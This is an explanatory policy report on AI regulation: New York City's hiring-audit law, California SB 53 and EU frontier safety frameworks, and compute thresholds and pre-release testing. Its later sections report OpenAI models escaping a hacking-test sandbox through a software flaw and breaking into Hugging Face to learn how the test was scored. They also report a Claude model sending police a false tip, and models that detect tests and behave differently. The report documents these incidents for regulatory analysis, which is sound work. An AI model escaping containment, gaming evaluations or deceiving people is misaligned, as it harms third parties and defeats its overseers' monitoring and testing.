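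Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, explain that these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and publication. They work for DCI Consulting, which conducts such audits. They also report that the 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published an audit, so checking them could reveal flawed audits but not an employer that had ignored the law entirely.

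The department mostly waited for complaints, and Hoodline (2026) reports that it received only two during the period. When state auditors tested the city's 311 helpline, 75% of their calls never reached the department. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer. Rejected applicants may not know that software scored them, so even a good helpline might not have received many calls.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. The lack of evidence is not very reassuring, because the department had done little to look for violations.

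### What better enforcement would fix

With unlimited inspectors, the department could make every covered employer commission an audit and publish it, even when the results are bad. It could also correct sloppy audits. In 54% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied, at least one impact ratio was above 1.00, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest group's rate as the rule requires. In 86% of them, the researchers could not find the date when the employer began using the tool, which the law requires employers to publish.

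Enforcement would help less with the definition. Inspectors could interview managers and compare scores with decisions to catch an employer that lied about how it used the software, but they could do nothing about one that really does weight three criteria equally. Stricter enforcement might even persuade more employers to reduce the score's official weight, because that is cheaper than an audit and safer than publishing a bad one. Employers can also stop using the software in the city, as one company told Wright and colleagues it had done.

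The flaws in measurement would remain even if every employer obeyed. An accurate, punctual audit can still use the median score instead of the employer's real cut-off, dilute the results with other companies' records and ignore disabled applicants. The department could fix some of this without new legislation, because the narrow definition and the use of the median come from its own rule. Under the statute, a bias audit includes testing for race and sex but can cover more. Requiring a minimum ratio would probably take a new law, since the current one lets employers use a tool if it has been audited and the audit has been published.

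### What the law has achieved

The main argument for the law is that it gave outsiders new information. Wright and colleagues criticize the law but credit it with making more information about some of the tools public and creating a market for auditors. Neither their analysis of impact ratios nor the study of 116 audits would have been possible on this scale without the law. The department explains in its guide that it initially set no requirements for test data so that good practice could develop in a fast-changing field.

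A minimum ratio would have had drawbacks too, since employers might have gone back to unaided human judgment, which can be just as biased and which no one has to audit. But disclosure reduces discrimination only if someone acts on it. The students usually couldn't find an audit in half an hour, and Burrows warns that the Trump administration is attacking the legal doctrine that lets people challenge a hiring practice because of its unequal effects.

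Other states have chosen different rules. According to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect since January 2026, which addresses the harm directly. Connecticut will require detailed notices from October 2027 but no bias audits, although its courts may consider an employer's own testing.

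The department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Timko and Schmidt report that it promised to train staff, track complaints, consult the city's technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year and ask for demonstrations of the software. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the state had found.

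Samuel Levine has since become the department's commissioner, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department also has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). The city has also passed *Local Law 25*, which orders a study of how these tools affect employees, and a bill introduced in May 2026 would create an office to take complaints about AI and recommend enforcement. The department rejected a wider search for violations before Levine took over, so under him it may do more than it promised the Comptroller.

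## Published safety frameworks under California and EU law

California and the EU require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to write their own safety frameworks. A framework sets out the dangers the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The developer must follow its framework and report serious incidents. As with the hazard plans of American meat plants, the government relies on the company's knowledge of its own operations, and the company decides how much to promise. New York City, by contrast, tells employers how to test their hiring software but doesn't make them act on the result.

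### What the rules require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that pass a threshold of training compute and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a developer must:

- publish and comply with a framework covering ten subjects, including its tests for dangerous abilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the risks of using its own models internally;
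- publish any material change to the framework within 30 days, with a justification;
- publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model;
- send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months; and
- report "critical safety incidents" to the same office.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A developer's framework only has to describe how the developer "approaches" each subject. The law sets no minimum, so a developer could lawfully write that it asks for help with outside testing when it sees a need. An analysis for the California Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch".

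Only the Attorney General can sue for a violation of these duties. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which a company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about every 26 minutes.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how a developer can meet its duties under the AI Act. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that signing is optional. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the safety chapter, while Meta declined and must show compliance another way. The Code covers harmful manipulation, which SB 53 leaves out, and requires independent outside testing of new frontier models. A developer can skip the outside testers if the model is as safe as an earlier one or if it can't find qualified experts, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS.

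The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. Article 101 of the AI Act lets it fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

| Rules | Event | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
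| EU Code | Serious disruption to critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| EU Code | A person's death | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| New York, from January 2027 | Safety incident | 72 hours |

California's deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, and only four kinds of event count:

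1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and a person dies or suffers an injury as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers an injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

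### Why a lawyer might advise promising less

SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its framework but not for writing a weak one. Suppose a developer releases ten models a year and plans to give outside testers four weeks with each, but expects to be too rushed to do so for one of them. If it promises the four weeks in its framework, the rushed release is a violation. If it writes only that it "may" consult outside testers, it can run the same tests without breaking its framework. A cautious lawyer would recommend the second wording, and the law offers no reward for the first. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a firm similarly avoids studying its hazards because the regulator can enforce any recommendations from the study.

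A $1 million fine is too small to support this argument on its own. A lawyer would probably worry more about the larger European fines and about a public lawsuit, in which the state could obtain internal documents. A company may accept some legal risk because a firm promise helps it win customers and recruit staff. Still, developers will probably use vague wording in the documents the law covers and keep their more specific promises elsewhere.

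### Separate documents for the law

In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and announced that its older Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) would remain voluntary. In May 2026 OpenAI similarly said that its existing Preparedness Framework would remain the foundation of its approach, including practices that "go beyond current legal requirements", while a new document would deal with specific regulatory duties (OpenAI, 2026).

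OpenAI designed its new *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet "baseline legal requirements", and the company's legal department oversees changes to it.

| | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (legal) |
|---|---|---|
| When a model has dangerous abilities | Safeguards before release at the "High" level, and during development at "Critical" | No release if the remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level, which OpenAI determines |
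| Manipulation of people | Persuasion dropped in 2025 | Covered, but with an "exploratory" approach |
| A model that works against its developer | High cyber ability triggers safeguards, although OpenAI disputes when | Three tiers of ability, mostly provisional |

The contents of the first row of the voluntary column come from The Decoder, which reported on the framework's 2025 revision.

Some of the legal document's wording is cautious and lawyerly. OpenAI "may solicit" the views of outside experts. It uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has reached a threshold, and it promises safeguards "as appropriate" without listing those each tier requires. The EU Code is stricter about outside testers, but for European purposes this document is only a public summary of a longer framework, which may be firmer.

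However, the law made OpenAI publish more about manipulation. OpenAI had removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found its argument for doing so "entirely unpersuasive" in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. The legal document has to cover manipulation because the EU Code does. It has no tiers for manipulation yet, but it commits OpenAI to a public position on a risk it had stopped tracking.

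Anthropic's pair of documents has drawn more criticism. Gallagher wrote *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* for the Midas Project, a group that campaigns for stricter rules on AI companies. Gallagher calls the compliance framework significantly thinner than the RSP and objects that it defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. Gallagher argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic followed the framework, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to comply with.

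### The promise to pause

Anthropic argued in December that SB 53 would ensure that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". On 24 February 2026, it openly dropped its best-known commitment, to pause development if it couldn't meet its own safety thresholds, in a new version of its RSP. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the RSP as a "voluntary framework". Even if the RSP had been the framework required by SB 53, the law would not have prevented the change, but it would have required Anthropic to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

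Competition explains this change better than law does. In a later version of the policy, Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem, since the overall risk depends on several developers and a company that holds back alone may only fall behind. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", according to Gallagher. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure, but his account shows that the lawyer's problem can arise without lawyers, because people have a reason not to find that a commitment applies when it would be burdensome to keep.

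*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, notes that under the new RSP Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards and began to publish Risk Reports, which assess its overall risk. Anthropic also published a list of non-binding safety goals. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which compares developers' safety practices, still urged Anthropic to restore the pause commitment. The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped similar promises.

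The evidence therefore supports a narrower version of the argument about lawyers. Anthropic and OpenAI published no less overall, but kept their more detailed promises in documents they describe as voluntary. A court might not accept that division, because the voluntary policies seem to fit SB 53's definition of a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The statute also bans materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them.

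### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation that a developer had broken SB 53 came five weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as its first model to reach High cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project alleged that this rating required safeguards against a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work, and that OpenAI had released the model without them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

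OpenAI's report on the model described the High rating as "activating the associated safeguards". The report also said the extra safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked this ability, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on proxy tests and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

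OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, disagreed, and the wording apparently seemed clear to at least one reader before the dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post about the 2025 revision, treats cyber capability as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment, and mentions no second condition in that passage. OpenAI could also have clarified the wording before the release, when no model depended on it.

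The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty is publicly known. SB 53 excuses a false statement that was reasonable and made in good faith, but this exception doesn't cover failing to follow the framework. A developer that broke its framework because it honestly misread it would therefore still be in violation. The state would have to prove the misreading, though, and vague wording makes that harder. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, found the alleged violation embarrassing because the law requires so little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

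More precise wording helps, but it doesn't end such disputes. According to Gallagher, xAI's August 2025 framework barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a particular test. A week later, before SB 53 took effect, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9% and argued that the limit didn't apply to coding models. Google's framework called for new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated a reasoning system, which then scored 84.6% on a test where the earlier Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, Google first replied that the older model's evaluations applied, and later that it had carried out additional ones.

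### The break-in at Hugging Face

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes a July 2026 test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from attacking computers. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only route out was an internal service that fetched software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, partly with stolen credentials. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own test.

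OpenAI thought the models were looking for the answers to the test. METR later concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that the models' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. METR also found that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

KQED reports that SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report this incident, because nobody died or was injured and the law excludes safety evaluations. The absence of deaths or injuries, along with damage far below $1 billion, rules out most of the law's categories of critical safety incident. Whether the exclusion for evaluations applies is less certain. It covers deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not deception of the developer. A prosecutor could argue that models which secretly left their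 sandbox had subverted OpenAI's controls and demonstrated a greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI could answer that exploiting a software flaw isn't deception. The text supports either reading, which makes it hard for a company to decide within 15 days whether it must report.

The EU Code seems to fit better, because its five-day deadline covers serious cybersecurity breaches and doesn't require an injury. But the Commission couldn't yet enforce the Code in July. According to KQED, OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities about the incident. KQED doesn't say which ones.

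A report would have come too late to prevent the attack, and OpenAI publicly disclosed it within days of Hugging Face's announcement. A reporting duty matters more when there is no outside victim to notice the incident. As KQED points out, nobody in government knows how often models have escaped at companies that chose not to disclose it. Even a report under SB 53 would be exempt from public records requests, and the public would get only an annual summary without names, beginning in 2027.

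Perfect compliance with OpenAI's legal framework might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI promised in the framework that "model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning limited outgoing connections. It had such a sandbox, and the models escaped through the one connection it allowed. The framework also did not clearly require OpenAI to monitor every run in which a model could use tools. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that OpenAI's monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and major training runs and did not cover all such runs.

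The voluntary framework might have done more. After the break-in, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment in large-scale internal deployment, the same safeguards at issue in February. If the February critics were right, stricter enforcement then might have led to better monitoring by July. But a hacking test may not count as a deployment, so OpenAI could have installed those safeguards and still left the test unmonitored.

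OpenAI responded to the attack by isolating risky workloads more strictly, pausing one kind of training for two weeks and keeping its largest planned run on hold. It now monitors all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, can use tools. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the activity it covers.

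No frontier law specifically required these measures, and OpenAI plans to write them into its voluntary Preparedness Framework, as one would expect from the argument about lawyers. However, the voluntary framework did have some influence on OpenAI's decisions. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber ability in its next model, Astra, and gave this as one of its reasons for slowing down. The framework calls for safeguards during development at the Critical level.

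### Lawsuits under other laws

State attorneys general have used older, broader laws to investigate the break-in. The Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena in August, and MLex's *OpenAI facing investigation by Alabama AG into AI-driven Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that it concerns possible violations of consumer protection law. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarising a Politico report, says that OpenAI had made binding security commitments to Bonta in 2025, when it restructured as a for-profit company. These included an internal committee to review the safety of each model.

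California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). The allegation concerns how dangerous OpenAI's conduct was, so OpenAI couldn't rebut it by showing that its published documents were complete. If the state wins, developers will have a reason to take precautions that their frameworks don't mention. But lawsuits take years, and this one was possible only because a victim noticed the attack.

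### The false tip in Philadelphia

Anthropic's case involved much less harm but a longer delay before disclosure. In July 2026, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders, and the tip was marked as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites...* (both 2026) report that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

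The delay probably broke no frontier law. Nobody was injured, the tip posed no catastrophic risk, and a false message to the police doesn't deceive the developer. A tip marked as spam would also be hard to describe as serious harm under the EU Code. Even if SB 53 had applied, its 15-day reporting period would have begun only when Anthropic discovered the tip. Anthropic would then have had to report to California's Office of Emergency Services, but would have had no duty to tell the Philadelphia police.

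Starting the clock at discovery makes sense because a company can't report what it doesn't know, but it also means that a developer with poor monitoring has fewer incidents to report. A duty to monitor would correct this, but SB 53 only requires developers to describe their approach to identifying incidents. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which prevents a test from sending anything to the police even if no one is monitoring it.

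### What defenders of the laws reply

The policy writer Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites, considers it a strength that SB 53 doesn't prescribe safeguards, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to choose good ones. OpenAI's experience gives his view some support, since a statute written in 2025 might well have required a sandbox without addressing the flaw in the package service.

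Publication also lets outsiders check whether a company does what it promised. Without a public framework, the Midas Project couldn't have compared GPT-5.3-Codex with OpenAI's promises, and the Future of Life Institute would have had much less to compare between companies. The leading developers published frameworks before any law required it, but SB 53 requires them to continue and makes a false account of compliance punishable. This benefit depends on how specific the frameworks are, because outsiders can't show that a company broke a promise to do whatever it considers appropriate.

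Whistleblowers may matter more, because they can see what isn't published. SB 53 protects employees who work on the most serious risks if they tell state or federal authorities about either a violation or a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. An employee can therefore report a danger even when the company is following its framework. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Kodama and Chen note that an older law also protects other Californian employees who report violations. CSIS notes that New York removed whistleblower protections from its bill before it passed.

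Defenders also describe SB 53 as a minimum standard. It leaves other legal duties in place, so OpenAI can't defeat California's lawsuit merely by proving that it followed its framework. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told KQED that the work isn't finished. But SB 53 bars cities and counties from making their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and a federal law could block far more state and local rules. OpenAI wants a single national regime that prevents harm instead of relying mainly on accountability afterwards. Anthropic proposes that Congress not override state law unless the federal rules are at least as strong as Anthropic's strictest proposals.

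Legislators could raise the legal minimum by requiring outside audits. One draft of SB 53 would have required them every year from 2030, according to another California Assembly analysis, but the legislature removed the requirement before passing the bill. Illinois kept an audit requirement in its own law, SB 315. Under the California draft, auditors would have assessed whether developers complied with their own protocols. Such an audit could have settled whether OpenAI followed its Preparedness Framework in February, but it would have been less useful in July, when the models escaped from a sandbox that matched the company's written description.

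## Training-compute thresholds and pre-release tests

SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice are meant for the most capable models, which lawmakers identify by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU sets the threshold at 10²⁵ operations, or ten trillion trillion, and California sets it at 10²⁶. Compute is a proxy for danger, but it is becoming a less reliable one. Developers must also evaluate models above the EU threshold, but a model can pass its tests and still behave badly in use.

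### How the calculation works

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and pieces of words it learns from. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a simple estimate for large language models:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*,

where *C* is the compute, *P* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter when the model predicts a token and about four more when the training program corrects the prediction.

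| | Large model | Efficient model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters used for each token | 400 billion | 37 billion |
| Training tokens | 15 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| Training compute | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Above the EU's line? | Yes | No |
| Above California's line? | No | No |

The large model is about the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024. The efficient model uses the figures that the Chinese company DeepSeek published for DeepSeek-V3, the basis of its R1 reasoning model. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Counting all 671 billion would give 6.0 × 10²⁵ operations and put the model over the EU's threshold, but the law counts the operations actually performed.

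A developer can also estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. With the European Commission's figures for one common chip, 10,000 chips would cross the EU's threshold in about 23 days and California's in about eight months. The estimate may be off by up to 30%.

Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations has "high impact capabilities". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed this threshold, which can be before training starts. The developer may argue that the model is an exception, for example because it is well behind the most advanced models, but must meet the duties for models above the threshold while the Commission decides. It can't base this argument on its safeguards,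 because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to manage the risk, not as proof that there is none.

CSIS, using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, counted three models above 10²⁶ in May 2026 and about fifteen between the two thresholds. It concluded that California's law, SB 53, would apply only to xAI and OpenAI. That count of companies is probably too low, since Anthropic had no model among the three but has published a framework to comply with the law. Outsiders have to estimate how much compute models use because, as *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes, companies don't necessarily disclose the exact amount or even track it.

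### Why a model below the line can be dangerous

Better training methods let a developer reach the same ability with less compute. Bertuzzi (2026) writes in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the EU's threshold reflects the technology of 2023. If new methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, an ability that took 10²⁵ operations in 2023 would take about 3.7 × 10²³ in 2026, far below either threshold.

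Small models have quickly caught up with larger ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) note in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that OpenAI's o3-mini matched o1 in mathematics and coding a few months after o1 came out. They think the mini models were probably trained with less than 10²⁶ operations. A Microsoft paper put the earlier o1-mini at about 100 billion parameters. By the formula, a model of that size would need about 17 trillion training tokens to cross the EU's threshold and about 167 trillion to cross California's.

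Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, creates a larger gap. Under the EU guidelines, a developer must count the compute used to generate private training data, but not the compute used to train the stronger model. Suppose the large model in the table generates 2 trillion tokens of training text, which takes about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations. Training a new 70-billion-parameter model on that text and 8 trillion other tokens takes another 4.2 × 10²⁴. The total of 5.8 × 10²⁴ is below the EU's threshold. Including the large model's own training would raise the total to about 4.2 × 10²⁵.

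New York tried to close this gap in a draft of its RAISE Act, which covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute, but legislators removed the clause. CSIS thinks they probably realised that developers might find ways to make small, powerful models without distillation, which the clause would not cover.

Further training can also change a model with little compute. Both laws count that compute when the original developer does the training. When another company modifies the model, the EU guidelines generally treat that company as the new model's provider only if it uses more than a third of the original compute. For the large model in the table, that means training on about 5 trillion more tokens. Fine-tuning, a short round of extra training for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*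 (2026). A company could remove a model's safeguards with far less than a third. The one-third rule is only indicative, so the European Commission could still act against a small but dangerous modification. The Commission expects that few modifications currently reach the threshold.

Finally, a developer or user can make a model more capable by using more compute when it runs. Reasoning models such as o1, which work through a problem before answering, do better on many tasks when they have longer to think. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing regime imposes a duty based on this kind of compute. It suggests that an ability requiring 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers immediately might require only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length or makes many attempts.

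The hundredfold saving is only illustrative, and extra thinking has limits. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, might not make good use of 100,000 times its usual running compute, because performance levels off until researchers find better methods. The paper proposes keeping the 10²⁶ threshold and adding a lower one, perhaps 10²⁴, for models given extra training to help them benefit from long reasoning.

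*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* would instead combine training and inference compute in one score, a weighted sum of their logarithms. With equal weights, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations would score the same as one trained with 10²⁶ if the first used 100 times as much compute per answer. This score may track ability better, but a developer can't know before release how much compute each customer will use.

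Compute thresholds can also cover too much. As chips get cheaper, ordinary models cross a fixed threshold and take up regulators' time. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it, although experts and governments had urged it to. The law requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The threshold was still 10²⁵ floating-point operations in late July.

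### Compute as a first filter

Critics of compute thresholds have not found a better property for deciding which models the law covers. Developers plan their compute before they start training, so they can find out early whether the law will apply. Calculating compute takes little work, and a regulator can compare the result with the chips a company owns. Testing for dangerous abilities takes much more work, and the results may not be clear until training is over.

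Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a law covering only models with known dangerous abilities would discourage developers from looking for them. A compute threshold applies whether or not the developer knows what its model can do.

Despite its criticisms, *Beyond Training* considers compute useful for identifying models that deserve a closer look. The European Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy" but the most suitable approach for now. A compute threshold does little harm if regulators examine the models it picks out and can also reach the ones it misses. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53, partly because a law limited to the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security".

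The European Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above that threshold. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists criteria that include the number of parameters and the size and quality of the training data. In principle, this power covers distilled models and efficient ones like DeepSeek's.

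In practice, the Commission has to notice a model before it can designate it. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A model that anyone can download may have thousands of copies by the time it is designated.

California has no such power. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's text of the law, acknowledges that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that new legislation may then be needed. Each year, starting by January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider whether developers can apply a definition early and simply, and whether outsiders can verify it. Those criteria favour compute over more accurate measures of danger.

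### What a pre-release test can miss

The EU requires developers to evaluate models above its training-compute threshold. Kodama and Chen explain that the Code of Practice recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before release, along with enough staff, computing power and access. This access may include a version of the model with few safeguards, so that testers can see what it can do. SB 53 doesn't prescribe any tests.

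Testing by the US federal government is voluntary. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, and the White House considered requiring a government review of such models before release. But the order it issued in June set up only a voluntary system, CSIS reports. By then the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

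Any test covers a small sample of what users will ask. If a model gives no dangerous answers in 1,000 attempts, testers can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 0.3% of the time on requests of that kind. With ten million such requests a day, that would allow up to about 30,000 failures a day. The test also doesn't measure dangers that the testers didn't think of.

Developers have a good deal of freedom in how they test. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026), a proposal for the EU's AI Office, points out that developers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and don't have to disclose these as decisions. A model that fails a test half the time has a 94% chance of passing at least once in four runs, so a developer that allows itself four runs and stops at the first pass will nearly always have a good result to report. The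 proposal would make such choices public without telling developers how to make them.

Testing time is also short. A team of five has about 800 working hours in twenty business days, and users of a popular chatbot may together spend more time than that with it in the first minutes after its release. The European Commission expects outside evaluators' methods to be inconsistent at first because the field is still developing.

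After the pre-release tests, a developer may give the model new tools, let it think for longer or connect it to other models. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a company with a highly capable agent that has no secret knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model that does. Each might pass its own test, but together they could be dangerous.

The EU guidelines partly address this by treating later versions from the same developer as one model and requiring the developer to assess its risks continuously. SB 53 requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model but lets the developer explain in its framework how it decides when a change is substantial. Google faced a similar question over its upgraded reasoning system.

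Some models can tell when they are being tested. The International AI Safety Report 2026, by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that this has become more common and that pre-release tests could therefore miss dangerous abilities. Such a model may behave differently when it doesn't detect a test, so its good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how it will behave after release.

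### The diesel precedent

Volkswagen defeated a compulsory emissions test in this way. It sold about 11 million diesel cars worldwide with software that detected official test conditions from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the discrepancy by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads.

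The comparison with AI fits in one important respect. Regulators relied on how the product behaved in tests, but they needed evidence from ordinary use, because repeating the same test more carefully would have produced the same clean result.

The comparison with Volkswagen fits less well on intent. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to cheat on emissions tests, and the company pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017. An AI model may learn to behave differently in tests without anyone at the company wanting it to. Its developer could then report the results honestly and still mislead the regulator. Fines deter cheating but can't deter honest mistakes, although they may encourage a company to check its tests.

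AI regulators also have less to measure. The law set a numerical limit for nitrogen oxides, and a short drive was enough to show that a car exceeded it. No comparable limit exists for the danger of a general-purpose model, and its worst failures may be too rare to appear in a month of ordinary use.

The Volkswagen emissions scandal involved an unrealistic test as well as cheating. Road tests in 2014 found that modern diesel cars from several manufacturers emitted on average about seven times the European limit, partly because the official laboratory test was gentler than real driving. Prosecuting Volkswagen dealt with a breach of the rules, but the EU also had to change the test. From 2017, it required new types of car to pass a road test. AI tests could similarly be unrealistic even if every developer and model behaved honestly.

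### Rules for companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid some of these problems by regulating large AI developers as companies, such as through a law covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. They compare this with banking, where a procedural failure can make a safe product risky overnight. Drugs don't usually become more dangerous after they leave the factory, so regulators can approve them one at a time.

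A law that regulates companies rather than individual models could cover dangers that no model test would find, such as a spy on the staff or the theft of a valuable training method. The definition of a "new model" would also matter less. A developer could report to the government at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found, and separately before any decision likely to make its systems much more capable, whether it called the result a new model or an update.

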